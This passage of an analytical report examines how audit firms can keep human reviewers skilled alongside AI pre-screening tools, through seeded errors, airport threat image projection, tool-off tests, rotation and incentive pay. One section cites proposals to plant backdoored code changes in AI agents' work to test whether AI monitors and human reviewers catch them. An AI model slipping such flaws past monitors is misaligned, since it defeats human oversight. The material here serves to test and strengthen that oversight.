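Errors planted in the raw ledger, before the tool screens it, show what share the tool and the auditors catch together. That rate is useful to a client, but it can hide a loss of skill among the auditors, as in the earlier example. To measure that loss, the firm has to plant errors in material the tool hasn't sorted, or among items it has cleared.

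The difference between two periods may also be luck. Statisticians usually choose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the catch rate falls from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of seeds needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

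For a fall from 80% to 60%, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives about 82 seeds in each period. Detecting smaller falls requires far more seeds.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeds needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 |

These numbers assume that the seeds are equally hard in both periods and that one result doesn't predict another. Eighty-two copies of the same false invoice would provide much less information. A reviewer who sees 293 flagged items a year would also notice 82 seeds every six months. Ten reviewers could share them, at eight or nine each, but the result would describe the team rather than any one person.

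The firm could mix the 82 seeds into its re-check sample of 3,000 cleared items, where they would make up 2.7% of the total. The same people would read the seeds and the real items under the same conditions, so their catch rate on the seeds is a reasonable estimate of u. If they found 80% of the seeds, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 89%. A cautious firm would use the lower figure and re-check about 4,200 items instead of 3,750.

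Several organisations and researchers have recommended tests of this kind for AI oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci list the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch among their indicators of whether human review is real. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations to consider.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies seed flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of the AI agents they use for their own research, and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. If five of those 50 contained seeded flaws, it would take about 16 weeks to collect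 82 results.

Apollo Research has used seeded failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has long used seeded errors through a method called threat image projection, which adds fictional bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of real baggage. The method is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the UK, which the supplier QinetiQ says it has supported for over 20 years.

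Threat image projection software pastes a stored image of a weapon onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. If she has found a fictional weapon, the software shows a message confirming it and removes the weapon, and she examines the image again. If she presses the button when there is no fictional weapon, colleagues inspect the bag itself. She also gets a message if she doesn't report a fictional weapon within a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

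Screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes them more likely to miss one. The projected images are meant to reduce this prevalence effect, and they also give screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Under EU rules, many airports give extra training to screeners whose scores fall below a minimum and let them resume screening only after they pass a test.

In the largest study in this area, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined how many images it takes to score a screener reliably. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Reliability here means the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for comparing groups, but it should be at least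 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for one person.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Reliable scores later required more images because average scores had risen, and it is hard to tell a good screener from a very good one when nearly everyone scores close to 100%. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to these scores, which is hard to defend when much of the difference between screeners may be luck.

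Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projected images, the odds of finding the item were nearly one and a half times as high. But screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

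It is less clear that projection makes screeners better at their job. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the stored images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate familiarity from improved skill, and they had no comparison group that worked without projection. The argument for the feedback relies largely on general research into motivation, with some support from Wolfe's laboratory work on short periods when targets were common.

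Many projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The share was 8% when the weapon appeared in a bag and 65% when it appeared among loose items in a tray.

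Projection onto passengers' bags also gives no usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system studied did not separate these rejections from mistakes. Software that instead inserts complete images of prepared bags can measure false alarms, because it can include harmless bags.

The method carries over best to reviewers who see every case, as these screeners did. In an audit with AI pre-screening, the firm would have to send reviewers some of the items the AI cleared to create a comparable test. Realistic errors are also harder to make for a ledger than for an X-ray. An X-ray image needs no supporting records, but a false invoice needs a plausible supplier, order and payment. Without them, the reviewer will notice the missing documents instead of the fault the firm wanted to test.

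### Planted errors in AI-assisted review

In recent experiments, researchers planted errors in work that an AI tool did or appeared to do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke one of the requirements.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A manager would have learned little by asking them whether they had checked the code properly, but something from a record of how long they took.

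In two other tasks, a failed check exposed the agent's mistake. Participants then caught 12 of 24 silent defects when these came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that an obvious error makes people more careful only briefly. But the second figure comes from six people, and participants overall did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Every participant received this feedback, so the rise might be due to either feedback or practice.

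Doctors also let planted errors through. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. For each of those four, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to adequately address the problem, according to Epocrates.

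Planting false alarms tests whether reviewers accept an AI's mistaken flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which carried AI marks on harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. In an audit, accepting false alarms leads to needless investigations, and a firm that planted only unflagged faults would overlook this problem.

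People don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

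A planted error can also show whether a change in how people review has worked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The design would have seemed successful if the researchers had measured only speed and confidence.

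These experiments measured how well people caught errors at one point in time, mostly while looking at an AI output. None of them measured lost skill, because they didn't follow people through years of using a tool.

### Proficiency tests with the tool off

To measure reviewers' skill separately from the tool's help, the firm has to test them with the tool off, on a set with many faults like the one described earlier. It collects cases whose answers are settled and divides them at random into several sets of similar difficulty, so that no reviewer sees the same case twice. Each reviewer completes one set before the firm introduces the tool and another every six or twelve months afterwards.

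*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, less senior doctors caught 80.0%, and the language model GPT-4 caught 82.7%. If a hospital repeated a test like this each year with new reports, it could see whether its doctors were getting worse at checking reports. It would need a separate test of how well they read the images.

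The sample sizes for seeded errors apply here too. If half the cases are faulty, a test with 82 faults has 164 cases and takes just over eight hours at three minutes per case. A test with 32 faults takes a little over three hours and can detect a fall from 90% to 60%, but would often miss a smaller fall.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual, so their scores show what they can do rather than what they usually do. Comparing these scores with the share of seeded errors they catch in daily work helps a firm distinguish lost skill from unused skill. If a reviewer finds 80% of the faults in the test but only 50% of similar faults seeded in her daily work, she still has the skill but isn't applying it, perhaps because of haste, too much trust in the AI or the rarity of faults. If she finds 50% in both and used to find 80%, she has probably lost skill, although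 the firm would need a comparison group before attributing the loss to the tool.

Proficiency tests in American clinical laboratories resemble everyday work more closely. Pistillo and colleagues note that laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples, or face sanctions. An audit firm could similarly slip a prepared file into a reviewer's normal workload on a day when the AI tool is off. But the reviewer might not have enough time for the file, so a poor score wouldn't prove lost skill.

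### Objections and remedies

**Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.** The gap between detection rates for projected weapons and for covert tests supports this objection. Easier planted errors would make an audit's re-checks look more reliable than they are. If reviewers found 80% of planted errors but only 60% of real faults, 3,750 clean items would rule out only fault rates above 0.13%, not 0.1%.

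The best seeds are probably copies of real faults that the tool missed and someone later found. There won't be many, so the firm will have to invent others. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how hard this is. Its author planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first attempt failed, and creating good errors turned out to require deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deleted sentence had explained how the researchers calculated their main outcome. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot.

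*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more systematic way to test AI reviewers. The researchers graded each planted error as subtle, clear or blatant and spread 12 errors across three copies of a paper, so that no copy contained an unusual number. They kept a fourth copy clean to count false alarms. They acknowledge that their errors may not match the mix found in real papers. Grading also matters when a firm compares results over time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate for silent defects ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A firm that used mostly easy planted errors one year and hard ones the next could mistake the lower catch rate for a loss of skill.

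**Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds.** They can remember a seed they have seen before, or notice traces of how the firm made it, such as an invoice created at an odd hour. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. An audit firm could also compare scores on old and new seeds, since a much higher catch rate on old ones would suggest that reviewers recognise them. It could also edit some correct entries in the same way without introducing errors, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which entries are seeds.

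Reviewers may also behave differently because they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that this probably makes detection look better than it is. If the firm plants errors all year, reviewers never know which case is a test, so they have a reason to take the same care with every case. Their score will be closer to their normal performance. A firm that runs only one short campaign may still get a score that is too high.

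**Planted errors can contaminate live records.** A false invoice might change a total in the accounts or lead an auditor to question a client about a supplier who doesn't exist. The firm can't rely on reviewers to remove planted errors, because the ones they miss are the most likely to remain. Airport screening software avoids this problem by adding a fake weapon only to the image on the screen. An audit firm could do the same by planting errors in a copy of the ledger and recording each one in a list that reviewers can't see. Software should use that list to remove every planted error before any result reaches the client, the accounts or the data used to retrain the tool. In code review, the system should keep any planted change out of the product, even if the reviewer approves it.

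A file may contain a real fault as well as the seeded one, so the auditor should review the original file after the seed is removed. Screeners must do the same with bags. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once she knows it contains no projected weapon.

In the worked example, reviewers with a skill of 80% would need to check 3,750 items, more than the 2,930 flagged items. If an ordinary transaction takes a third as long to review as a flagged one, these re-checks add about 43% to the reviewers' work. The firm would still spend only about 12% of the time needed to review the whole ledger, compared with 8% without re-checks.

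Reviewing unflagged cases can also find errors to correct, which offsets some of the effort. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the American food assistance programme SNAP. When the AI detected fewer errors than the main scenario assumed, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it if they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. With an AI that found every detectable error, 21 met the target without the ordinary reviews and 27 with them, so the ordinary reviews made the results less dependent on the AI. These results come from a model with assumed success rates, not a trial, and the simulated reviews were meant to correct payments, not to measure the AI's performance.

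The firm could spread its 3,750 re-checks over a year, at about 72 a week. If the tool's catch rate fell to 50%, reviewers with a skill of 80% would have a 95% chance of finding at least one silent miss within about ten weeks. They would also have about a 25% chance of finding one in that time if the tool were working normally, so after any find the firm could immediately re-check another 730 items. In those items, reviewers would find about three more faults on average if the catch rate had fallen to 50%, but usually none if the tool were working normally.

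## Ways of organising audit work that keep reviewers able to check

Tests can show an audit firm that its reviewers are losing skill, but a few hours of testing a year won't keep them in practice. To do that, the firm has to change how it divides work between people and the AI tool. Researchers, regulators and firms have suggested several arrangements that exercise different parts of a reviewer's skill (searching, knowing how sound cases vary, knowing the rules and diagnosing). Few of these arrangements are supported by long-term evidence.

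### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

The reviewer records her own verdict on a case before the screen shows the tool's verdict. She has to work out each case herself, so she keeps practising diagnosis and applying the rules. If the case is a long contract, she also practises searching it.

Most of the evidence for this arrangement concerns over-trust. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three measures meant to stop people from automatically accepting an AI recommendation all failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry.

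Answering first doesn't necessarily teach people much. *Verification Learning Theory* describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But if they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than they would have from finding out whether they were right. An auditor who judges first may therefore keep the skill she has without adding to it. The firm could help her learn by using cases with settled answers and explaining the right answer after she has given her own.

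One short experiment suggests that independent reasoning matters for later skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

People who have formed their own view may also be slow to give it up. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten sets of decisions from fields such as medicine and misinformation detection. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. Judging first may therefore protect a firm from some of the tool's mistakes but also lead reviewers to ignore good advice.

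Hiding the score from a reviewer doesn't help much if she knows that the tool flagged everything in her queue. The firm could add one randomly chosen cleared item for each flagged one. Her queue would grow from 293 items a year to 586, and the share of faulty items would fall from 32% to 16%. She would then have to judge each item for herself, and she would see some ordinary entries again.

Having reviewers answer before they see the tool's verdict takes longer than showing them the verdict at the start, and it can annoy them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in Buçinca and colleagues' study, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A busy reviewer can get around the requirement by entering a quick guess and waiting for the tool's answer, so the firm would need to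 check how accurate the first answers are.

### Regular work with the tool off

Reviewers can also keep in practice by reading some unsorted transactions without the tool. This exercises all four parts of the skill, including the two that pre-screening takes away. If each of the ten reviewers in the hypothetical audit read 500 such transactions a year, that would be 5% of her old load.

| One reviewer's year | Before the tool | With the tool | With the tool and 500 blind items |
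|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions read | 10,000 | 293 | 793 |
| Sound transactions | 9,900 | 198 | 693 |
| Faults to find in unsorted material | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Faults of the kind the tool misses | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

She reads 2.7 times as many items as she would with the tool alone. If an ordinary transaction takes a third as long to review as a flagged one, her reviewing time rises by nearly 60%. The firm still spends only about 13% of the time a full review of the ledger would take, compared with 8% without the practice.

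That work gives her reasonable practice with sound entries but very little with faults. Five faults a year can cover at most five of the 20 kinds in the earlier example, and she would see a fault the tool had missed only about once in four years. The firm therefore has to add past or constructed faults. Adding 50 would bring the set to 550 items with about 55 faults, enough for two or three of each kind. She can also get immediate feedback on the added faults, because the firm knows the answers. But faults would make up 10% of the set, so the practice would be easier than a real outage, when only 1% of items are faulty.

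Some of this reading can serve as both practice and the blind re-check described earlier. Together, the ten reviewers would read about 4,850 cleared items a year, and the re-check needs 3,750 if reviewers have a skill of 80%. A firm that already pays for re-checks could share them among all its reviewers and get most of the practice at no extra cost.

Reviewers need extra time for this, or they will hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Reviewers fitting 500 more items into the same working year might also let more faults through, including among the flagged items.

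Aviation has the longest experience with having people regularly practise work that is usually automated. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recounts that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government inspectors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flying and could not easily find out how often they did it. An audit firm could easily make the same mistake by recommending that reviewers practise without AI but not recording whether they do.

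Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, also cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recent flight practice was a stronger predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience or time since flight school. If auditing is similar, a senior auditor's 20 years of manual work won't fully protect her from losing skill. But the study was observational, so pilots who flew more may have differed in other ways. Flying an approach by hand also depends on physical control much more than auditing does.

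The results may discourage a firm that tries this arrangement late. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person either follows an AI that is right 80% of the time or works independently. After a history of AI-led work, independent work is worth 0.780 and AI-led work 0.800, so the firm would do better to stay with the AI. After a history of independent work, independent work is worth 0.849. These values follow from the model's assumptions, but they show how a short trial with the tool off could mislead a manager. The trial would measure what people can do after years without practice, which may be much less than they could do with practice.

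### Rotation between screening and full review

In a rotation, reviewers spend most of the year on flagged items and the rest reviewing some clients' accounts in full. A reviewer who spent one month a year on full reviews would read about 830 unsorted transactions, with about eight faults among them. She would also follow one company's books closely enough to learn how its entries fit together, which she couldn't do with a random selection from many ledgers.

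Rotation leaves long gaps between turns. Someone on rotation might go 11 months without searching a ledger, whereas a reviewer who reads 500 items spread over a year handles about ten a week. Studies of skill decay differ on how fast people forget, but several found large losses well before 11 months. Shorter, more frequent turns would help, although each changeover takes time.

Operators of American nuclear reactors follow a strict version of this idea. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* explains that a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. The minimum shift requirement comes to 56 hours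 a quarter, or 224 hours a year, while 500 transactions at three minutes each take 25 hours a year. The comparison suggests that 5% is a modest amount, though it doesn't show that auditors need as much practice as reactor operators, since the consequences of a mistake are so different.

Researchers and practitioners have recommended rotation for AI-assisted work without testing it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes that people alternate between working with AI and without it, and take on increasingly hard tasks on their own. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, but mainly to protect overseers' attention. Rotation for that purpose could move a tired reviewer to another screening desk, which would not help her keep her skill at searching.

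The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest to testing this kind of rotation, but its doctors kept searching while the software was on. An audit firm would also have to maintain the rotation under deadline pressure. In the busy season, managers will be tempted to keep everyone on flagged items because that clears the most work.

### A separate audit group that never sees the tool's output

A firm could instead keep a few reviewers entirely away from the tool. For example, two of the ten could each continue to read 10,000 unsorted transactions a year. They would keep practising every part of the skill, and the tool's output could not influence them.

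Their work also checks the tool independently. The 20,000 transactions they read contain about 200 faults, ten of which the tool has missed. With a skill of 80%, they would find about eight of those ten, if the tool's misses are no harder for them to find than other faults. If all ten reviewers read 500 transactions each, they would cover only 5,000, which would contain two or three of the tool's misses. The separate group therefore gives the firm far more information, but it reads four times as many transactions.

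Keeping two of the ten reviewers skilled lets the firm monitor the tool, but it helps little in an outage. If the other eight now find only 60% of faults, all ten together would find 640 of the year's 1,000 faults with the tool off, compared with 600 if everyone had lost skill and 800 if no one had.

Berger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this by recombining existing decisions from their ten datasets and compared it with giving people AI advice. Independent judging was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). A second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

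But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and about 17 points less accurate than people alone. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People seem to have found the same cases hard as the AI did. The gains came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right.

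An audit firm creates a separate group mainly to catch the tool's mistakes, so it should settle disagreements by having someone go back to the invoices and bank records, not by asking a third party to vote. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show whether independent judging preserves skill.

The group could fail if its members see the tool's flags in shared files, or if the firm closes it because it seems slow compared with the screening team. Relying on very few people is also risky, as the accounting firm AccComp found when its "key user" left.

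### Simulated cases for newcomers

Newcomers can learn from simulated audits what their older colleagues learned from years of routine work. A simulated ledger can contain far more faults than a real one, and the trainer knows where they all are. For example, a set of 2,000 entries with 200 faults would give a trainee ten examples of each of the 20 kinds of fault. She would finish it in 100 hours at three minutes an entry. Before the firm had the tool, a reviewer needed two years to come across 200 faults.

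Deloitte is trying something like this in England and Wales. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes a three-year graduate programme that was due to start in September 2026. Trainees take 12 of their 14 professional exams in the first year instead of spreading them over three. That year they also do a work placement and carry out mock audits, partly by traditional methods and partly with AI. They might perform a cash reconciliation by hand, checking a company's cash records against the bank's, and then review one produced by an AI tool. In the second year they work on real audits from start to finish.

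Pairing the two exercises is sensible, because a trainee who has done a reconciliation knows where one can go wrong. But Deloitte had aims for the programme beyond preserving manual skill. Its UK head of audit, Allee Bonnard, told ICAEW that AI is changing some of the manual tasks trainees used to perform, so the firm needs them to take on work involving judgement earlier. The mock audits may therefore have to replace much of the routine practice juniors used to get, rather than add to it.

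The first graduates have only just started, so nobody knows how well they will find errors unaided. Deloitte's *Early Careers Opportunities in Audit & Assurance* shows that the firm's apprentices will stay on the established four-year pathway, but comparing the two groups will be difficult. The apprentices join straight from college, so any difference could have other causes.

The other large firms are also changing their training. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), for which City AM asked all four firms, reports that each has recently completed a major overhaul or is working on one. PwC's UK firm decided not to automate or offshore some routine tasks, so that juniors learn to see where accounts require judgement, its chief people officer, Phillippa O'Connor, says in The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026).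 Training on real work avoids the problem of unrealistic simulations, but PwC gives up some of the savings from AI. O'Connor also says that a graduate trainee now does what a senior associate did three to five years ago, so PwC's juniors, like Deloitte's, have less time to learn the basics.

The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, also favours simulation. Carl Mayes of the AICPA, quoted by Thomson Reuters, argues that juniors should do the underlying work themselves before they supervise an AI tool doing it.

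Medicine provides some evidence for training reviewers on simulated cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a 2011 review which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. It adds that someone has to assess, task by task, whether the exercises reproduce the range of cases in routine work. A simulated ledger will probably be tidier than a real one and contain only the faults its designer thought of.

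The European professional society for endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. Pedersen and colleagues mention it as a response to unresolved questions about how doctors and AI work together. It shows that a medical profession now treats working with AI as something to teach, but it isn't evidence that doctors who complete it will keep their ability to work without AI.

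Simulation at the start of a career also can't prevent later loss of skill. A trainee who reaches a catch rate of 80% on mock audits and then spends five years reviewing flagged items will practise searching as little as her senior colleagues do. She would need to return to the simulator regularly, which would be another form of work with the tool off.

### Pay and career credit for checking

The arrangements so far give reviewers a chance to practise, and paying them for good checking is meant to make them take that chance. In a 2025 paper, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that such payment gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

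Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer effort she values at £1 and catches 80% of the tool's errors. The firm can't see how hard she works, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. If the tool is wrong in a share p of cases, checking raises her chance of the bonus by only 0.8p, because it changes the result only when the tool is wrong and she catches the error. She will check only if 0.8p times the bonus is at least £1, so the bonus must be at least £1 ÷ (0.8p).

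| Tool's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct item |
|---|---|
| 10% | £12.50 |
| 1% | £125 |
| 0.1% | £1,250 |

At an error rate of 1%, the firm pays £125 on nearly every item to obtain £1 worth of effort. No firm would do this, so it would either stop paying for careful checks or stop claiming that reviewers do them.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that any payment rule that depends only on whether the finished work is correct has the same problem, including rules based on spot checks or on agreement between colleagues. A cleverer rule can make the payment rise more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the tool's error rate approaches zero.

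The result depends on that restriction. A firm could instead pay reviewers only for correcting real mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of £125 per correction would cost an average of £1 per item. But only one in 1,940 cleared items is faulty, so the bonus there would have to be about £2,400 to keep the same average. A reviewer might check thousands of items before earning a bonus, and few people would stay careful for such a distant reward.

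Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they find. If 5% of items contain a planted error and a reviewer finds 80% of them, a £25 bonus earns her an average of £1 per item reviewed. That is enough to make checking worthwhile, and it stays the same however accurate the tool becomes. The scheme works only if she can't tell which items have planted errors, because otherwise she will check those and ignore the rest.

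Even this incentive weakens when reviewers lose skill. A reviewer who finds only 40% of the seeds can expect 50p for effort that costs her £1, so she has no financial reason to check. Higher pay might persuade her to retrain if the firm gives her time for it, but without practice it only rewards reviewers who already have the skill.

Bastani and Cachon also assume that reviewers weigh effort against money. But auditors have professional duties and reputations to protect, and many would check carefully without a bonus. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which explains the research to managers, argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each application, which fits that view, but they had no professional licence at stake.

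In this account, firms may also rationally prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged. They may also do better with a tool that is predictably weak at certain tasks, since reviewers then know where to concentrate. For example, a firm could tell reviewers that the tool handles duplicate invoices well but often misses entries posted to the wrong account. This would make their checking more efficient, but it would further narrow the range of checks they practise.

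In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at KPMG in India writes that reviewing jobs attract few people because they seem to lead nowhere. He proposes giving reviewers credentials and a path to senior roles. This could help a firm keep the reviewers it has trained, but he offers no evidence that it would make them better at finding errors.

Checking AI output can also discourage reviewers. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases or search for points the system had wrongly awarded. An audit firm that designed the job around those preferences might have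 happier reviewers, but the reviewers would see fewer of the ordinary cases they need for practice.

### Which arrangement helps with which failure

A pre-screening tool can stop working, silently miss faults, or give the reviewer a wrong verdict. The table rates how much each arrangement would help in each case. No study has compared all six, so the ratings are judgements based on what people practise under each arrangement.

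| Arrangement | Tool stops | Tool silently misses faults | Tool gives a wrong verdict | Tested for preserving unaided skill over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | A little | Only if cleared items are in the queue | A lot | No. Tested for over-trust and short-term learning |
| Regular work with the tool off | A lot | Yes, if someone follows up the misses found | Some | Not directly. Observational evidence from pilots |
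| Rotation | A lot for people who have just had a turn | Only for clients under full review | Some | No, only proposed for AI-assisted work |
| Separate group | A little | A lot | Only in cases the group also reads | No. Accuracy tested by recombining old decisions |
| Simulated cases | Yes, until the skill fades | Not unless trainees later re-check cleared items | Yes, if the cases include wrong verdicts | No. Medical evidence covers learning, not retention alongside AI |
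| Pay and credit | A little | Only if reviewers see cleared items | Yes, for people who still have the skill | No. The main results are mathematical |

Periodic work with the tool off is the most broadly useful option, and a firm can combine it with blind re-checks. A firm that mainly worries about the tool getting worse unnoticed would get more from a small separate group. Where the tool drafts verdicts on documents that auditors could read themselves, it makes the most sense for auditors to reach their own judgment before seeing the tool's.

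All of these measures have to be in place before the tool fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an example in which people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above a required minimum until then, they have to start 37% above it. AccComp retrained its accountants too late, after it had already withdrawn the software.

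A firm that wants to minimise its costs may still decide against practice. In a numerical illustration from the same paper, a firm with a very good automated checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for a firm with a poorer one. The firm with the better checker saves money by doing no routine practice, but it finds only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% at the other firm. It can immediately raise its detection rate to 50.6% by accepting a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, which requires no extra skill but creates many more items to investigate.

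If the firm with the good checker had to be able to find at least half of the errors whenever the checker failed, its costs would rise by about 15%. The same requirement would cost the other firm nothing, because it already keeps enough skill. These figures come from assumed values, so they don't predict what an audit firm would pay. They do suggest that a regulator who wants auditors to stay in practice may have to require it, especially at firms with the best tools. The rule would also need to state which errors an auditor must be able to find, because hours of practice alone don't show that she can find them.
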